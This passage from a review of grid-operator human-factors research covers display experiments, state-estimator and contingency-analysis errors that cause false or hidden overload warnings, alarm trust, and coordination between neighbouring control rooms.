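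But the contours slowed the second task, partly because the shading sometimes covered the capacitors the students needed to click. When no capacitor was covered, the numbers group was still faster, but by much less. The contour displays also took about a quarter of a second longer to redraw after each action. Showing numbers and contours together did not give students the advantages of both, since they seemed unable to ignore one while using the other. The researchers therefore suggest putting contours on an overview screen and leaving them off the substation diagrams where operators switch equipment.

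These are the best-controlled display experiments in the field, but the task favours contours in one respect. A computer can pick out the lowest of 118 voltages instantly, so a one-line message naming the bus might have worked better than all three displays. Contours could be more useful for showing how far a low-voltage area extends, which the students did not have to judge. The students were also new to the network, whereas an operator knows where the capacitors are. Commonwealth Edison and the Tennessee Valley Authority put live voltage contours in their control rooms in 2001, before the researchers published these results.

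In two further experiments with power-systems students, the Illinois group found that animating the flow of power along lines could improve speed and accuracy on certain tasks (Wiegmann, Essenberg and colleagues, 2005, *Human Factor Aspects of Power System Flow Animation*).

### What contours leave out

A contour shows estimates between the measured points, and it can hide the measurements themselves. Suppose one bus is at 92% of its normal voltage and five close neighbours are at 98%. If the software averages the six equally, the contour shows 97% there. If it shades only voltages below 96%, the low-voltage bus would not be shaded.

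Gruchalla, Molnar and Johnson (2023) found in *Reevaluating Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* that contour maps lose extreme values in this way. They then ran a controlled study with 30 professional power-system research engineers. The distortions significantly affected how well the engineers identified values outside the normal range. The engineers were also less confident with contours than with glyphs (separate symbols for each bus).

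This contradicts the Illinois result less than it seems to. The Illinois students compared contours with printed numbers on a grid of 118 well-spaced buses, and glyphs may combine the quick visual impression of colour with the precision of a separate mark for each bus. The newer work also used different networks, with frequency on a transmission system and voltage on a local distribution system, where buses are much closer together, according to the published data set, *Visualization Encoding Experiments for Power Systems Analysis* (Gruchalla, Molnar and Johnson, 2022).

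Contour maps can also mislead because they blend the voltages of buses that are close on the ground, even if the wires connecting them are long. *Alternatives to Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* (Lyons-Galante, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two buses that are 85 metres apart on the ground but more than four kilometres apart along the wires. One alternative examined in the paper gives each bus its own cell of solid colour, so that its value is not averaged with others.

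### PNNL's experiments with seven professionals

Experiments with students can show whether a display is easy to read, but not whether it would help an experienced operator run a grid. In August 2009, PNNL tried to answer the second question with seven professionals from three utilities in Washington State (Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues, 2009, *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*). Four were system operators, and the others were a chief operator, a senior operator who coordinated training and a generation dispatcher. Six were between 41 and 60 years old. All had worked in a balancing role, five had transmission experience and none had been an RC.

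All seven participants were in both experiments. In the first, some had a new PNNL contingency map, and the control group had the same kind of results in a table. In the second, some had a new PNNL phasor state estimator, which uses phasor measurements to warn operators when a reading from the field is probably wrong. The control group had only the simulator.

Participants worked alone on a laptop with a second monitor, explained their thinking aloud and could phone a facilitator who played other roles. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the screen recording and asked participants what they had noticed and why they had acted as they did. Two experts from other utilities then rated each performance on 11 items, from "far below average" to "far above average". The items followed the team's decision model and covered recognising the situation, finding the relevant cues, forming an explanation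 and choosing an action.

| | Contingency map | Phasor state estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings of the tool users | Lower than controls in all four areas | Higher than controls in all four areas |
| Overall difference, first rater | *p* = 0.17 | *p* = 0.19 |
| Overall difference, second rater | *p* = 1.00 | *p* = 0.35 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the overall differences came close. The researchers also compared each of the four areas separately for each rater, which made 16 tests, and three of these gave *p* values below a looser threshold of 0.1. Chance alone would typically produce one or two. All three came from the same rater, who judged that the control group was better at recognising the situation in the first experiment, and that tool users were better at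 recognising it and at finding the cues in the second.

### What the null result can show

Greitzer and colleagues blame the small sample and the lack of training. The first explanation is clearly right, because with only seven people, an exact test based on ranks could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. There are 35 ways to divide seven people as evenly as possible, into groups of three and four. The most extreme results possible are that every tool user outperforms every control, or the reverse. These are two of the 35 arrangements, so the smallest possible *p* value is 2 ÷ 35, or 0.057.

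The experiments could therefore have missed a large benefit or a large harm, so they provide almost no evidence that the tools were useless. By a standard calculation, two groups of about 26 people each give an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 of a standard deviation). Far fewer people would be needed if each operator used both displays on matched scenarios, in varying order, because researchers could then compare each operator's performance on the two displays.

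Lack of training is another plausible explanation. Many transmission companies did not use contingency analysis at the time, and some participants had never heard of it. One control-group participant opened the table of results, closed it after a few seconds and later said it was hard "because you don't know what it means". Operators today should be more familiar with such results, so the same map might do better now. The researchers also suggest that participants had got used to unfamiliar tools by the second experiment, which could explain the higher ratings for the phasor tool.

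But the ratings could be due to poor design rather than poor training. The map opened with every possible loss selected, used the same colour for voltage problems and overloads, and did not rank the losses by severity. Participants asked the researchers to change all three. They also wanted the phasor tool to have a more noticeable alarm and a clearer message about what it had detected. Only a trial with trained operators could distinguish between these explanations.

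The ratings are a further weakness. The two experts' scores correlated at only 0.52 in the first experiment and 0.72 in the second. The screen recordings would also have shown the raters who had the tool, which could have influenced their scores. Scores in the four areas often rose and fell together, which Greitzer and colleagues take as support for their decision model. The same pattern could equally arise if a rater formed one general impression of each participant and scored all four areas to match.

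The descriptions of individual participants are more informative than the statistics. In the first experiment, two lines of the simulated grid were already out of service, and the worst further loss would have been a pair of lines from Farlie to Grange. That loss would have put another line, from Baker to Amus, at 170% of its limit.

Participant 6 had the map, learned to use it unaided and correctly picked out the Farlie–Grange loss. The participant then cut generation at Farlie, raised it at Doyle and imported power. If the Farlie–Grange lines had tripped after these changes, the Baker–Amus line would still have reached 150% of its limit, and another line would have become overloaded, at about 130%. Starting a gas turbine would have helped, but Participant 6 did not start one because managers at work always questioned operators who did.

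Participant 5, who was in the control group, never recognised that losing the Farlie–Grange lines was dangerous. They worried about losing a large generator, started units at Grange and Uxbridge, and cut off some customers. These steps left their grid more secure than any other participant's, even against the loss of those lines. But Participant 5 already knew the simulated grid, and admitted afterwards that cutting off customers had been premature.

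Two people's choices cannot be attributed to one display, but the cases show that finding the worst danger and choosing a good remedy are separate skills. The Illinois students' results support this, since contours helped them find the problem but slowed them in fixing it. Greitzer and colleagues recommend software that recalculates the contingencies within seconds, so that operators can try a change, see whether it creates a new overload and adjust it.

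PNNL also studied displays for a utility in 2009 and 2010, and Greitzer (2011) published an abridged account, *Overview Report*. The original report of about 180 pages remains private because it discusses the utility's own system, according to the copy at T&D World.

### Phasor displays that operators did not use

In February 2012 the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), a group of utilities, researchers and vendors, asked twenty operators, supervisors and other operations staff what they thought of phasor displays. The participants watched short videos of four vendors' products during four disturbances, including the loss of a large generator and a growing oscillation. NASPI's *Phasor Tools Visualization Workshop Technical Summary* (2012) reports that most liked being able to start from an overview and open more detail when they needed it. Most found flashing symbols distracting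 and preferred graphs and maps to large tables. They disagreed about contours, even when viewing the same vendor's product. Many thought some displays suited an engineer studying a disturbance afterwards better than an operator dealing with it.

These are the participants' first impressions of videos they could not control, given while the vendors were listening. The workshop did not measure whether anyone understood a disturbance sooner with one product than with another.

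The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the US Pacific Northwest, later commissioned a longer study. For *Improving Operator Situation Awareness by Phasor Measurement Unit (PMU) Data Visualization* (2018), Rantanen, Fokoué and colleagues watched dispatchers at work during several visits to Bonneville's control centre between December 2015 and January 2017. They also received 11 replies to an online survey.

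The control centre already had several new phasor displays, but the dispatchers did not use them, called them useless and resented the space they took up on the video wall. When the researchers asked why, they learned that no procedures were linked to the displays, so a dispatcher who saw something unusual had no instructions for dealing with it. In the survey, dispatchers ranked the phase angle, one of the main quantities that phasor measurements add, seventh in importance out of ten, and the typical respondent checked it less than once an hour. The answers varied too much between people and jobs for the researchers to rely on them, but they suggest that dispatchers may not use a display even when it is accurate.

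Rantanen and colleagues based their own designs on these criteria:

- The display should go on the video wall, because dispatchers work as a team and need to see the same overview.
- Dispatchers should be able to spot trouble developing before an alarm sounds.
- A brief event should stay visible long enough for a busy dispatcher to notice it.
- Related quantities should appear close together, so that dispatchers can see how they interact.

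The third criterion is the hardest to meet, because phasor data can change within a fraction of a second while a dispatcher may look up only every few minutes. One prototype stacks plots of voltage, frequency and phase angle on a shared time axis. The axis stretches the most recent seconds and compresses older data, so an event shrinks gradually instead of sliding off the screen. The plots show how fast each quantity is changing, so a bus with abnormal changes stands out from hundreds of steady ones. Other prototypes use animated maps, which show where a disturbance is. A dispatcher has to watch a map for a while to follow the changes, but can read the plots at a glance. No single design met all the criteria, and the researchers concluded that a map and a time plot would have to appear side by side.

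The team had planned to test whether the displays improved operators' performance, but never did so, even in a simulator. They developed the prototypes with data from simulated earthquakes, ice storms and other rare events. These dispatchers had ignored earlier displays because nobody had told them what to do with the information. The new designs are meant to shift work from reacting to alarms towards analysis, but they do not address that objection. An oscillation display would be a good place to start because its purpose is simple. Dispatchers told the researchers that they mainly need to know which power station an oscillation comes from, so that they can phone the station and have it fixed.

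Later work has focused on how to test displays. In *Eye Tracking Assisted Human Factor Analysis Platform for Power System Situational Awareness* (2022), Mao, Idehen and colleagues combined an eye tracker with a grid simulator and tried it on a postdoctoral researcher and a first-year graduate student. The student spent 69% of the viewing time on one part of the map, while the researcher spread attention more evenly. The trial demonstrates the equipment, but comparing two people who differ in experience cannot show whether a display is good. Overbye and colleagues trace voltage contours to a 1994 EPRI project, but the evidence for EPRI's advice on overview graphics comes mostly from operators' preferences.

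### Showing operators a model's output

None of these experiments involved a machine-learning recommendation, but several of their results can inform how to present one. Both participants in PNNL's interviews described the grid by its stations and the paths between them, such as "Farlie–Grange". A model may instead identify equipment by a bus number, which an operator would have to translate before judging the recommendation. The recommendation should therefore use the names on the operator's own diagrams and highlight the equipment there.

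A recommendation should also include the expected result. An operator who sees only "raise Grange by 200 megawatts and lower Farlie by 200" has no way to judge the instruction. Participant 6's plan looked sensible until a new calculation showed that it would cause an overload. A better display would show the loading of the affected lines before and after the change, list any new problems and let the operator try a smaller or larger change. The switching diagram should have no shading that could cover the controls.

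Displays also need to show uncertainty. NASPI's human-factors experts asked the workshop's operators to check whether each display made suspect or incomplete data obvious, and predictions need the same check. If a model predicts that a line will reach 95% of its limit after the recommended change, the operator might accept that as safe. If the display gave the likely range as 85% to 105%, the operator would see that an overload was possible and could run a full study first. A smooth coloured map of predictions would hide this range, just as a contour hides an extreme voltage. The range would have to be accurate, and operators would need a procedure for when it crosses the limit. Otherwise they may ignore it, as Bonneville's dispatchers ignored their phasor displays.

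## Why do operators distrust contingency analysis and state estimation?

Operators may also ignore a display because they doubt its numbers. Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto interviewed staff at 11 firms on the western North American grid for *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability in the Western* (2013). They found that operators sometimes did not rely on the state estimator or real-time contingency analysis because they thought the results gave no useful guidance. The reasons were errors in the network model, wrong information about which equipment was in service, and missing data from neighbouring companies.

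These faults are in the software's inputs, not its calculations. They can produce a false violation, which is a warning about an overload that would not happen, or hide a real violation.

### From a wrong input to a wrong result

The state estimator starts with measurements from the field and a model of the network, which includes the position of each switch. It assumes a voltage for every part of the grid, calculates what each meter would then read, compares this with the actual readings and adjusts the voltages. It repeats these steps until the adjustments become negligible. The solution is the state that gives the smallest total, over all the meters, of

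[(measured value − calculated value) ÷ typical error of the meter]²

A residual is the difference between a measured value and its estimate. A large residual often means a meter is faulty, in which case the software can discard the reading and solve again. Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) then starts from the estimated state, so an error in the estimate can affect every nearby outage it simulates.

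Suppose a city gets all its power over identical parallel lines, each limited to 1,000 megawatts. Meters record the flow on lines 1 and 2 and the total arriving in the city, and the software gives the three measurements equal weight. Line 3 is out of service except in the fourth row of the table. RTCA simulates the loss of line 1 and calculates the load on line 2.

| Error | Line 2 according to RTCA | Line 2 in reality | Result |
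|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 carry 450 MW each, but line 1's meter reads 900 | 105% | 90% | False violation |
| Lines 1 and 2 carry 525 MW each, but line 1's meter reads 0 | 88% | 105% | Hidden violation |
| Lines 1 and 2 carry 600 MW each, but the model shows line 3 in service | 65% | 120% | Hidden violation |
| All three lines carry 400 MW each, but the model shows line 3 out of service | 107% | 60% | False violation |
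| Lines 1 and 2 carry 600 MW each and have a new limit of 1,400, but the model still has 1,000 | 120% | 86% | False violation |

In the first row, the software assigns the two identical lines the same flow, *f*. It minimises (900 − *f*)² + (450 − *f*)² + (900 − 2*f*)², which gives 525 megawatts, so if line 1 trips, line 2 has to carry 1,050. The residuals are 375 megawatts at the faulty meter and 75 and 150 at the others, so the software can identify the bad reading. Once that reading is removed, the estimate falls to 450 and the false violation disappears. But this works only because the other readings are inconsistent with the faulty one. If line 1's meter were the only source of information, its residual would be zero even if the reading were wrong.

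A wrong switch position is harder to detect. In the third row every meter is right, but the software fits the readings to three lines when only two are carrying power. It estimates 436 megawatts per line, which leaves residuals of 164, 164 and 109. If it discards the reading with the largest residual, it loses good data and still gets the wrong answer.

This error is easy to make because many switches have no remote indication. Whitely and colleagues explain that the model treats such a switch as closed unless someone in the control room marks it open. The state estimator can fill in a missing flow, but not a missing switch position. An operator who has just spoken to the crew that opened the switch may therefore know it is open while the model still treats it as closed.

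In the last row, the residuals are all zero because the measurements and connections are correct and only the limit is out of date. RTCA can therefore be wrong even when the residuals are small. Whitely and colleagues describe a large company that connected a new project before adding it to the model. Managers granted an exception because the next model update was months away and delaying the project would have brought large fines. The real-time analysis was wrong until the update. The California grid operator avoids this by refusing to energise equipment until it is in the model.

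RTCA can also simulate the wrong event, even when the state estimate is perfect. The western grid relies on remedial action schemes, which automatically trip a generator or a line when they detect a preset condition. If RTCA leaves out a scheme that the operator knows is switched on, it may list an overload that the scheme would prevent. Anderson and colleagues point out that some schemes act when voltage stays low for a certain time. RTCA calculates only the voltage after it settles, so it can miss an action that an earlier dip would trigger.

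Cold weather caused another mismatch in the upper Midwest in January 2019. Circuit breakers that contain insulating gas may not be able to interrupt a fault if the gas pressure falls too far. Some owners block such a breaker from opening and leave the neighbouring breakers to clear the fault, which disconnects more equipment. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* warns that the outages RTCA simulates may then not match those a fault would actually cause.

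### When the software finds no solution

Sometimes the adjustments never settle on an answer, which engineers call a failure to converge. In the foreword to *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (Vinnakota and Nuthalapati, 2024), power engineer Anjan Bose traces the problem to the origins of state estimation in the 1960s. Engineers then tried to calculate the state of the grid directly from live measurements, but small errors in the readings prevented a solution. They solved that problem by looking for the best fit instead of an exact one. Measurements that arrive at slightly different times still add errors, particularly when they pass through several control centres.

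Larger contradictions can prevent the state estimator from finding even a best fit. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company whose backup data link had a corrupted database, which matched incoming readings to the wrong equipment. When the estimator switched to the backup, hundreds of devices outside the company's area appeared to change position. Two parts of the model became isolated, and the estimator stopped producing valid solutions. SCADA still worked, but the company also lost RTCA. It asked its RC to monitor contingencies while its own staff used a simpler calculation of how power shifts when a line trips.

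An outdated model can have the same effect. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes several companies that had not updated their models after neighbouring networks changed, so good data from those neighbours no longer matched the models. To get the software working again, some staff removed the conflicting readings or gave them less weight, and some froze the neighbour's data at the last good solution. These measures restore a solution, but part of it may then be out of date.

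Frozen data are more dangerous when nobody knows about them. Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, summarises a case in which a software fault let the state estimator keep solving with power-flow readings that had stopped updating. A failure to converge would have been safer, because staff would have noticed it. The company later added alerts for analogue measurements, such as flows, that do not update for 15 minutes and for digital ones, such as switch positions, that do not update for an hour.

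NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 EMS failures, of which 103 (47%) involved the state estimator or RTCA. The median EMS failure lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Reported losses of the two programs fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, but NERC thinks this was because a rule change in 2019 led companies to stop reporting partial failures. Companies can report only the failures they can see, so the figures are little help in estimating how often the software runs normally but gives a wrong answer.

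### How rare errors can fill a list

Even a very low error rate can produce a list of mostly false violations. Suppose a company simulates 2,000 contingencies every five minutes, or 576,000 a day. If 0.01% of the results are false violations, there will be about 58 a day. If there are also five real violations that day and RTCA catches them all, only 8% of the 63 violations the operator sees are real.

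In this example, most of the listed violations are false, even though the software is almost always right, because real violations are rarer than errors. For half of the listed violations to be real, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 115,000.

The share of listed violations that are real also depends on the state of the grid. On a stormy day with 50 real violations and the same 58 false ones, 46% of the list would be real. An operator who learned on quiet days that the list is usually wrong would then be too sceptical. However, the number of false violations might also rise, because storms change which equipment is in service.

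But in practice, errors persist from one run to the next, so the count overstates the number of separate events. One switch with the wrong position in the model can produce the same false violation every five minutes. At that rate, all 58 false violations could come from a single error that lasted just under five hours, and the five real ones could come from one overload that lasted 25 minutes. The operator would then have seen one real problem and one false one. The 8% figure is the share of displayed violations that were real, and a company that wants to know how often its warnings are right should count events instead.

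A false violation that persists takes less work to deal with, because the operator can investigate it once and ignore it afterwards. But ignoring it can also cause the operator to miss a real problem. In the fourth row of the earlier table, RTCA wrongly puts line 2 at 107% because the model shows line 3 out of service. If line 3 then really trips, the figure rises to 120% and the warning becomes true. The operator would see a familiar entry with a somewhat higher number.

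### Doubting warnings and trusting silence

When a warning is often false, people stop responding to it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of trust, compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well). An operator who ignores RTCA's list shows low compliance, but may still show high reliance by assuming that the grid is secure when the list is empty. Operators have reason to comply less when RTCA lists false violations, and to rely on it less when it fails to show real ones.

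Designers can usually reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) explains that designers typically set a low threshold for warnings because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. RTCA's 95% threshold for "potentially harmful" losses has a similar purpose. A lower threshold would help with small measurement errors, but no sensible threshold would catch the third case in the table, where RTCA calculates 65% and the true value is 120%.

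The best field evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from air-traffic control, where software warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close or that one is too low. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. The estimates were based on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so the nuisance counts may include valid alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

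Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to check 497 conflict alerts and found that 47% were false. They found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, as controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

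This suggests that people can tolerate many false warnings if they can check for danger themselves. An air traffic controller can see two aircraft converging on the radar. A transmission operator can make a similar check for familiar lines, as in the mental sum for Seattle and Renton, but not for 2,000 contingencies. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more likely with RTCA than with conflict alerts, although the comparison is indirect and the share of false violations in the example is invented.

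False warnings can also damage trust in true warnings that look or sound the same. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African airspace, makes this point about a conflict alert that shares its sound with other alarms. RTCA has the same weakness if it shows violations caused by known model errors in the same list and colour as real ones.

Operators also get much more feedback about false violations than about hidden ones. If they investigate a false violation, they may find the open switch or the missing scheme, but a hidden violation gives them nothing to investigate. Experience can therefore lead them to doubt RTCA when it reports a violation but not when it reports none.

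### Half the contingency lists switched off

NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness* (2018) describes a case in which the absence of RTCA results was misleading. A company's operator discovered that RTCA's results were wrong after an RC phoned the company about a particular contingency. Half of the contingency lists were disabled, so RTCA showed no results for some of the losses it should have covered. The state estimator's solution still carried a valid time stamp.

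An operations support engineer had made the change by accident while running a study in the back office. The engineer opened the contingency list in a new window, which belonged to the live system, not the study. The EMS would have warned the engineer if a colleague had locked the live system, but nobody had. The EMS also had no alarm for disabled contingency lists.

The time stamp was correct, but it showed only that the state estimator had run recently. An operator could easily have taken it to mean that the whole assessment was current and complete. A short list of violations would have looked the same whether the grid was secure or the software had not checked it. A count beside the list, such as "1,000 of 2,000 contingencies studied", would have shown the difference.

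The company restored the lists and told its support staff to keep the live system locked. NERC suggests further ways to make the mistake less likely: separate computers for studies, different coloured borders for live and study windows, and restrictions on who can change the live system. It also recommends that, if the RC and the company see different results, they find out whether someone has disabled a tool by accident, which would help to catch mistakes that still happen. The company discovered the problem this way, but only because the RC asked about a contingency that happened to be missing.

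Southwest Power Pool, an RC for part of the central United States, had a longer failure. NERC (2022) fined it $280,000 because its RTCA alarms for some high-voltage equipment were disabled from January 2016 to May 2017. The fault affected 1% of the lines and 8% of the transformers that Southwest Power Pool monitored. Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties* adds that a program for checking the RTCA database had switched off the alarms, and that staff noticed only when they introduced a new check. The local company's own alarms still worked. For more than 16 months, the absence of an RTCA overload warning for this equipment could have meant either that the equipment was safe or that the alarm was off.

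### How much of the distrust has anyone measured?

The interviews by Whitely and colleagues are the most detailed evidence of distrust, but they do not show how common it is. The 11 firms were not a representative sample, and two of them were generating companies. The interviewees included managers and engineers as well as operators. The researchers promised them anonymity and did not verify what they said. The study dates from 2013, and companies have since had more than a decade to improve their models.

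Some interviewees described a lack of need rather than distrust. Staff at one small transmission company saw little use for a network model because their grid had few possible configurations and they knew it well. They might change their minds if the grid grew, whereas an operator who has seen RTCA give wrong answers needs evidence that it has improved.

Two older projects surveyed the industry more widely. Sauer, Tomsovic and colleagues (2004), in *Integrated Security Analysis Final Report*, asked selected operators in the eastern and western United States how effective their analysis tools were. NERC's *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations, Final Report* (2008) followed a three-year investigation prompted by the 2003 blackout, and describes its survey as the most comprehensive ever conducted of the industry's practices. It aimed to recommend minimum capabilities and best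 practices for real-time tools, and later became the basis for a NERC project on monitoring standards. Such surveys can establish which tools companies have and what staff think of them. To measure compliance, researchers would have to record how often operators act on true and false violations, preferably in a simulator where the researchers know which violations are true.

There is also evidence that control rooms now depend heavily on these tools. Vinnakota and Nuthalapati recall that in the early 1980s operators hesitated to run the state estimator because it could slow down their SCADA displays. Today, they write, operations almost stop if it fails, and a support team responds even when a single run doesn't produce a solution. Their account is based on long experience rather than a survey. Control rooms can also depend on the tools without trusting them, since NERC requires regular assessments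 whether or not operators believe the results.

### When is distrust justified?

Distrust is justified when an operator knows of a specific fault that affects the result, such as an open switch that the model shows as closed, but it is harder to justify when it extends to everything the software produces. Whitely and colleagues report that if the modelling is imperfect, the results are "worthless and ignored". That is too sweeping, because a wrong switch position in one city may have almost no effect on the results for lines 500 kilometres away. An operator who ignores all the results because of one known error may miss real violations elsewhere.

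But operators often cannot tell how far an error spreads. In 2021, staff of NERC, its regional bodies and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviewed how companies assess the grid after losing data or tools. T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* reports that they held on-site discussions with nine participants. ReliabilityFirst's slides on the review, *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper August 2021* (2023), list questions for companies, including how they tell a data problem from a model problem and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator. If a company has not answered these questions in advance, its operators have to answer them during a disturbance. Any machine-learning recommendation based on the same estimate would have the same problem.

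Whitely and colleagues recommend that when a contingency happens, the company should check whether RTCA had identified it and how accurate the prediction was, so that operators can base their trust on evidence. For example, if RTCA predicted that losing line 1 would put line 2 at 92% and the meter then shows 91%, the operator has a good reason to believe the next prediction for those lines. If line 2 instead reaches 120%, engineers can look for a wrong switch status or an outdated limit. Unexpected losses are rare, but planned outages could provide many more tests, because the company can compare the flows before and after it takes a line out of service. These tests would also cover lines for which RTCA had predicted no violation.

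## How do neighbouring control rooms keep a common picture of the grid?

Some of the errors that make operators doubt RTCA begin in another company's area, where someone has opened a switch or connected a line and the operators' own model does not include the change. *A Distributed Optimization Approach to the Multi-Regional Day-Ahead Clearing Process* (2020) notes that generation and demand in several areas drive the flow on lines near a border. Operators who know only the state of their own company's equipment therefore cannot tell how safe that equipment is.

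Human-factors researchers use two concepts to describe what people in different control rooms need to know. Shared situation awareness means having the same understanding of the things they both need. In distributed situation awareness, people, displays and documents hold different but compatible parts of the knowledge a job requires. Salmon (2008), in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, compares a team to a machine in which each cog has to fit only the cogs next to it.

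### One overload and two companies

Suppose Northern and Southern are neighbouring TOPs. Northern's line A carries 800 megawatts. Southern's line B carries 700 megawatts and has a limit of 900. If line A tripped, 30% of its power would move to line B, which would then carry 700 + 0.3 × 800 = 940 megawatts, or 104% of its limit.

| Knowledge | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Losing line A would put line B at 104% | Both operators and the RC |
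| Who is going to act, and by when | Both operators and the RC |
| A crew is working close to line A, so a trip is more likely | Northern's operator in detail; the others need only the higher risk |
| Which generators could relieve line B, and how fast | Southern's operator |
| Whether that change would overload a third company's line | The RC |

Shared SA covers the overload and the plan for dealing with it. An analyst could identify shared items by listing what each job requires and finding where the lists overlap. One source for such a list is the goal-directed task analysis that Endsley, Connors and colleagues carried out for transmission operators after the 2003 blackout. Distributed SA covers the whole table, including facts that only one person holds.

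Now suppose Southern's operator changes generation and brings line B down to 640 megawatts. Losing line A would then leave line B at 880 megawatts, or 98%. An hour later Northern's operator reroutes some power, which raises the flow on line A to 950 megawatts and leaves line B unchanged. Losing line A would now overload line B again, at 925 megawatts or 103%. Neither operator knows this, although both read their own lines correctly.

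Someone applying shared SA would say that Northern's operator lacked a fact both operators needed, and would show the calculation for line B in both control rooms. Someone applying distributed SA might give Northern's operator only a limit for line A and an instruction to phone before exceeding it. With line B at 640 megawatts, that limit is (900 − 640) ÷ 0.3, or about 867 megawatts. This gives Northern's operator less to watch, but the limit soon goes out of date. If line B returned to 700 megawatts, the limit would fall to about 667 megawatts, and Southern's operator would have to remember to tell Northern's.

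Companies can also agree in advance how much of a line's capacity each may use. *A Distributed Optimization Approach* describes this as the most basic form of coordination between the organisations that run regional grids and markets in the United States. It prevents overloads with little communication, but one area may leave part of its share unused when the other could have used it to cut costs.

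### Knowledge networks in British switching work

Salmon, Neville Stanton and their colleagues based their case for distributed SA partly on observations of a British electricity network. The network carries power at 275 and 400 kilovolts and links 341 substations, so although they call the work energy distribution, it is close to that of a North American TOP.

Salmon describes two jobs in full, with 11 participants. At a substation in East London, staff took three transformer circuits out of service for maintenance and to install a new transformer. The other job involved two substations and a crew on the overhead line between them. In both, an operator in a central control room issued switching instructions by phone to qualified staff on site, and an operator at a separate centre coordinated safety. Two observers sat with the control-room operator and another went to a substation. They recorded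 conversations and afterwards interviewed key participants about their decisions.

The researchers then drew a knowledge network for each job. Each node is a piece of information somebody used, such as "circuit", "isolation" or "switching instructions", and each link is a relationship between two of them. Shading shows who used which node. A node with many links and short paths to the others counts as key information.

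| Role | Pieces of information used, London job | Pieces of information used, two-substation job |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | 53 | 67 |
| Safety-centre operator | 44 | 57 |
| Senior authorised person on site | 77 | 84 |
| Authorised person on site | 77 | 91 |
| Overhead-line contact | n/a | 43 |

The staff on site used the most information because they handled the locks, fuses and earthing equipment. The control-room operator had a broader but less detailed picture, which was sometimes out of date because the operator could not always reach field staff by phone and did not always know where they were.

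Salmon concludes that the participants had compatible rather than shared SA, and suggests that designers consider giving people the information their role requires instead of everything. *Distributed situation awareness in command and control* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on three jobs in the same network, similarly describes each person's awareness as "disparate but complementary". These publications and *Representing situation awareness in collaborative systems* come from one research programme, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

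The conclusion about design goes further than the evidence. The definition of shared SA that Salmon quotes from Endsley and Jones requires people to agree only on what they both need, and Endsley separately expects each team member to know what their own job requires. Finding that a substation engineer knows more about fuses than a control-room operator is therefore also consistent with shared SA. The British staff also took care to share some knowledge exactly. The person on site wrote down each instruction and read it back, so that both people had the same understanding of which equipment to switch.

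The counts are also inconsistent. In the two-substation job, a breakdown by phase gives the safety-centre operator 26 pieces of information in one phase and none in the other six, yet the total is 57. At least one of these figures must be wrong or incomplete. More importantly, a count does not show whether anyone's understanding was correct. Salmon acknowledges that the method does not score the quality of SA, and judges SA adequate largely because the work finished safely. Both jobs were planned and took place within a single organisation, so they show how people can divide up knowledge when procedures and roles are clear, but not how two companies cope with an unexpected overload.

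### What operators phone each other about

For PNNL's 2007 study of conversations between companies, Guttromson and colleagues went through 619 pages of telephone transcripts from the day of the 2003 blackout, covering just over seven hours, more than 50 organisations and more than 400 speakers. They chose nine conversations that represented common activities and recorded what information people exchanged and why. They also analysed interviews with eight experts involved in the blackout investigations, conducted their own interviews with four operators and regional coordinators, and used notes from discussions among 14 operators and 12 trainers.

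Many callers asked about the physical state of the grid, such as whether a line had tripped, how heavily it was loaded or what its emergency limit was. These questions were predictable, and most of the answers could have come from a display or another data source. In other calls, they asked what options a neighbour was considering, what the neighbour had already done and how long the next step would take. Nearly a third of the exchanges were greetings or checks that the caller had reached the right person.

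The interviews suggested several reasons why operators ask about data that is already available. An operator may want to know whether a number is measured or estimated, or whether it is still current. Two control rooms may use different software or receive different measurements from the same area. The interviews also covered the feeling of "driving blind" beyond one's own boundary. A phone call lets an operator check the data with someone closer to the equipment.

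It is unclear how many of the calls were avoidable. Guttromson and colleagues say in one place that the information was available and in another that it could have been available, and they also say that incompatible software kept companies from sharing it. The transcripts do not show what each caller had on screen. The researchers also selected conversations in which people exchanged information about the grid, so the study cannot show how often operators failed to phone a neighbour when they should have.

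A call can also fail to change the listener's mind. *A Decade After the NE Blackout, Reliability Up But Human Issues Persist* (Behr, 2013) describes a reliability coordinator in Indiana phoning FirstEnergy at 15:57 on the day of the blackout. He and others had already been making anxious calls to its operators for an hour, and one caller had told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

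### Why more shared data would not end the calls

Guttromson and colleagues argue that operators would still phone each other even if every control room had complete data from all its neighbours. Measurements show the grid's current state, but operators also need to know what other people intend to do to it.

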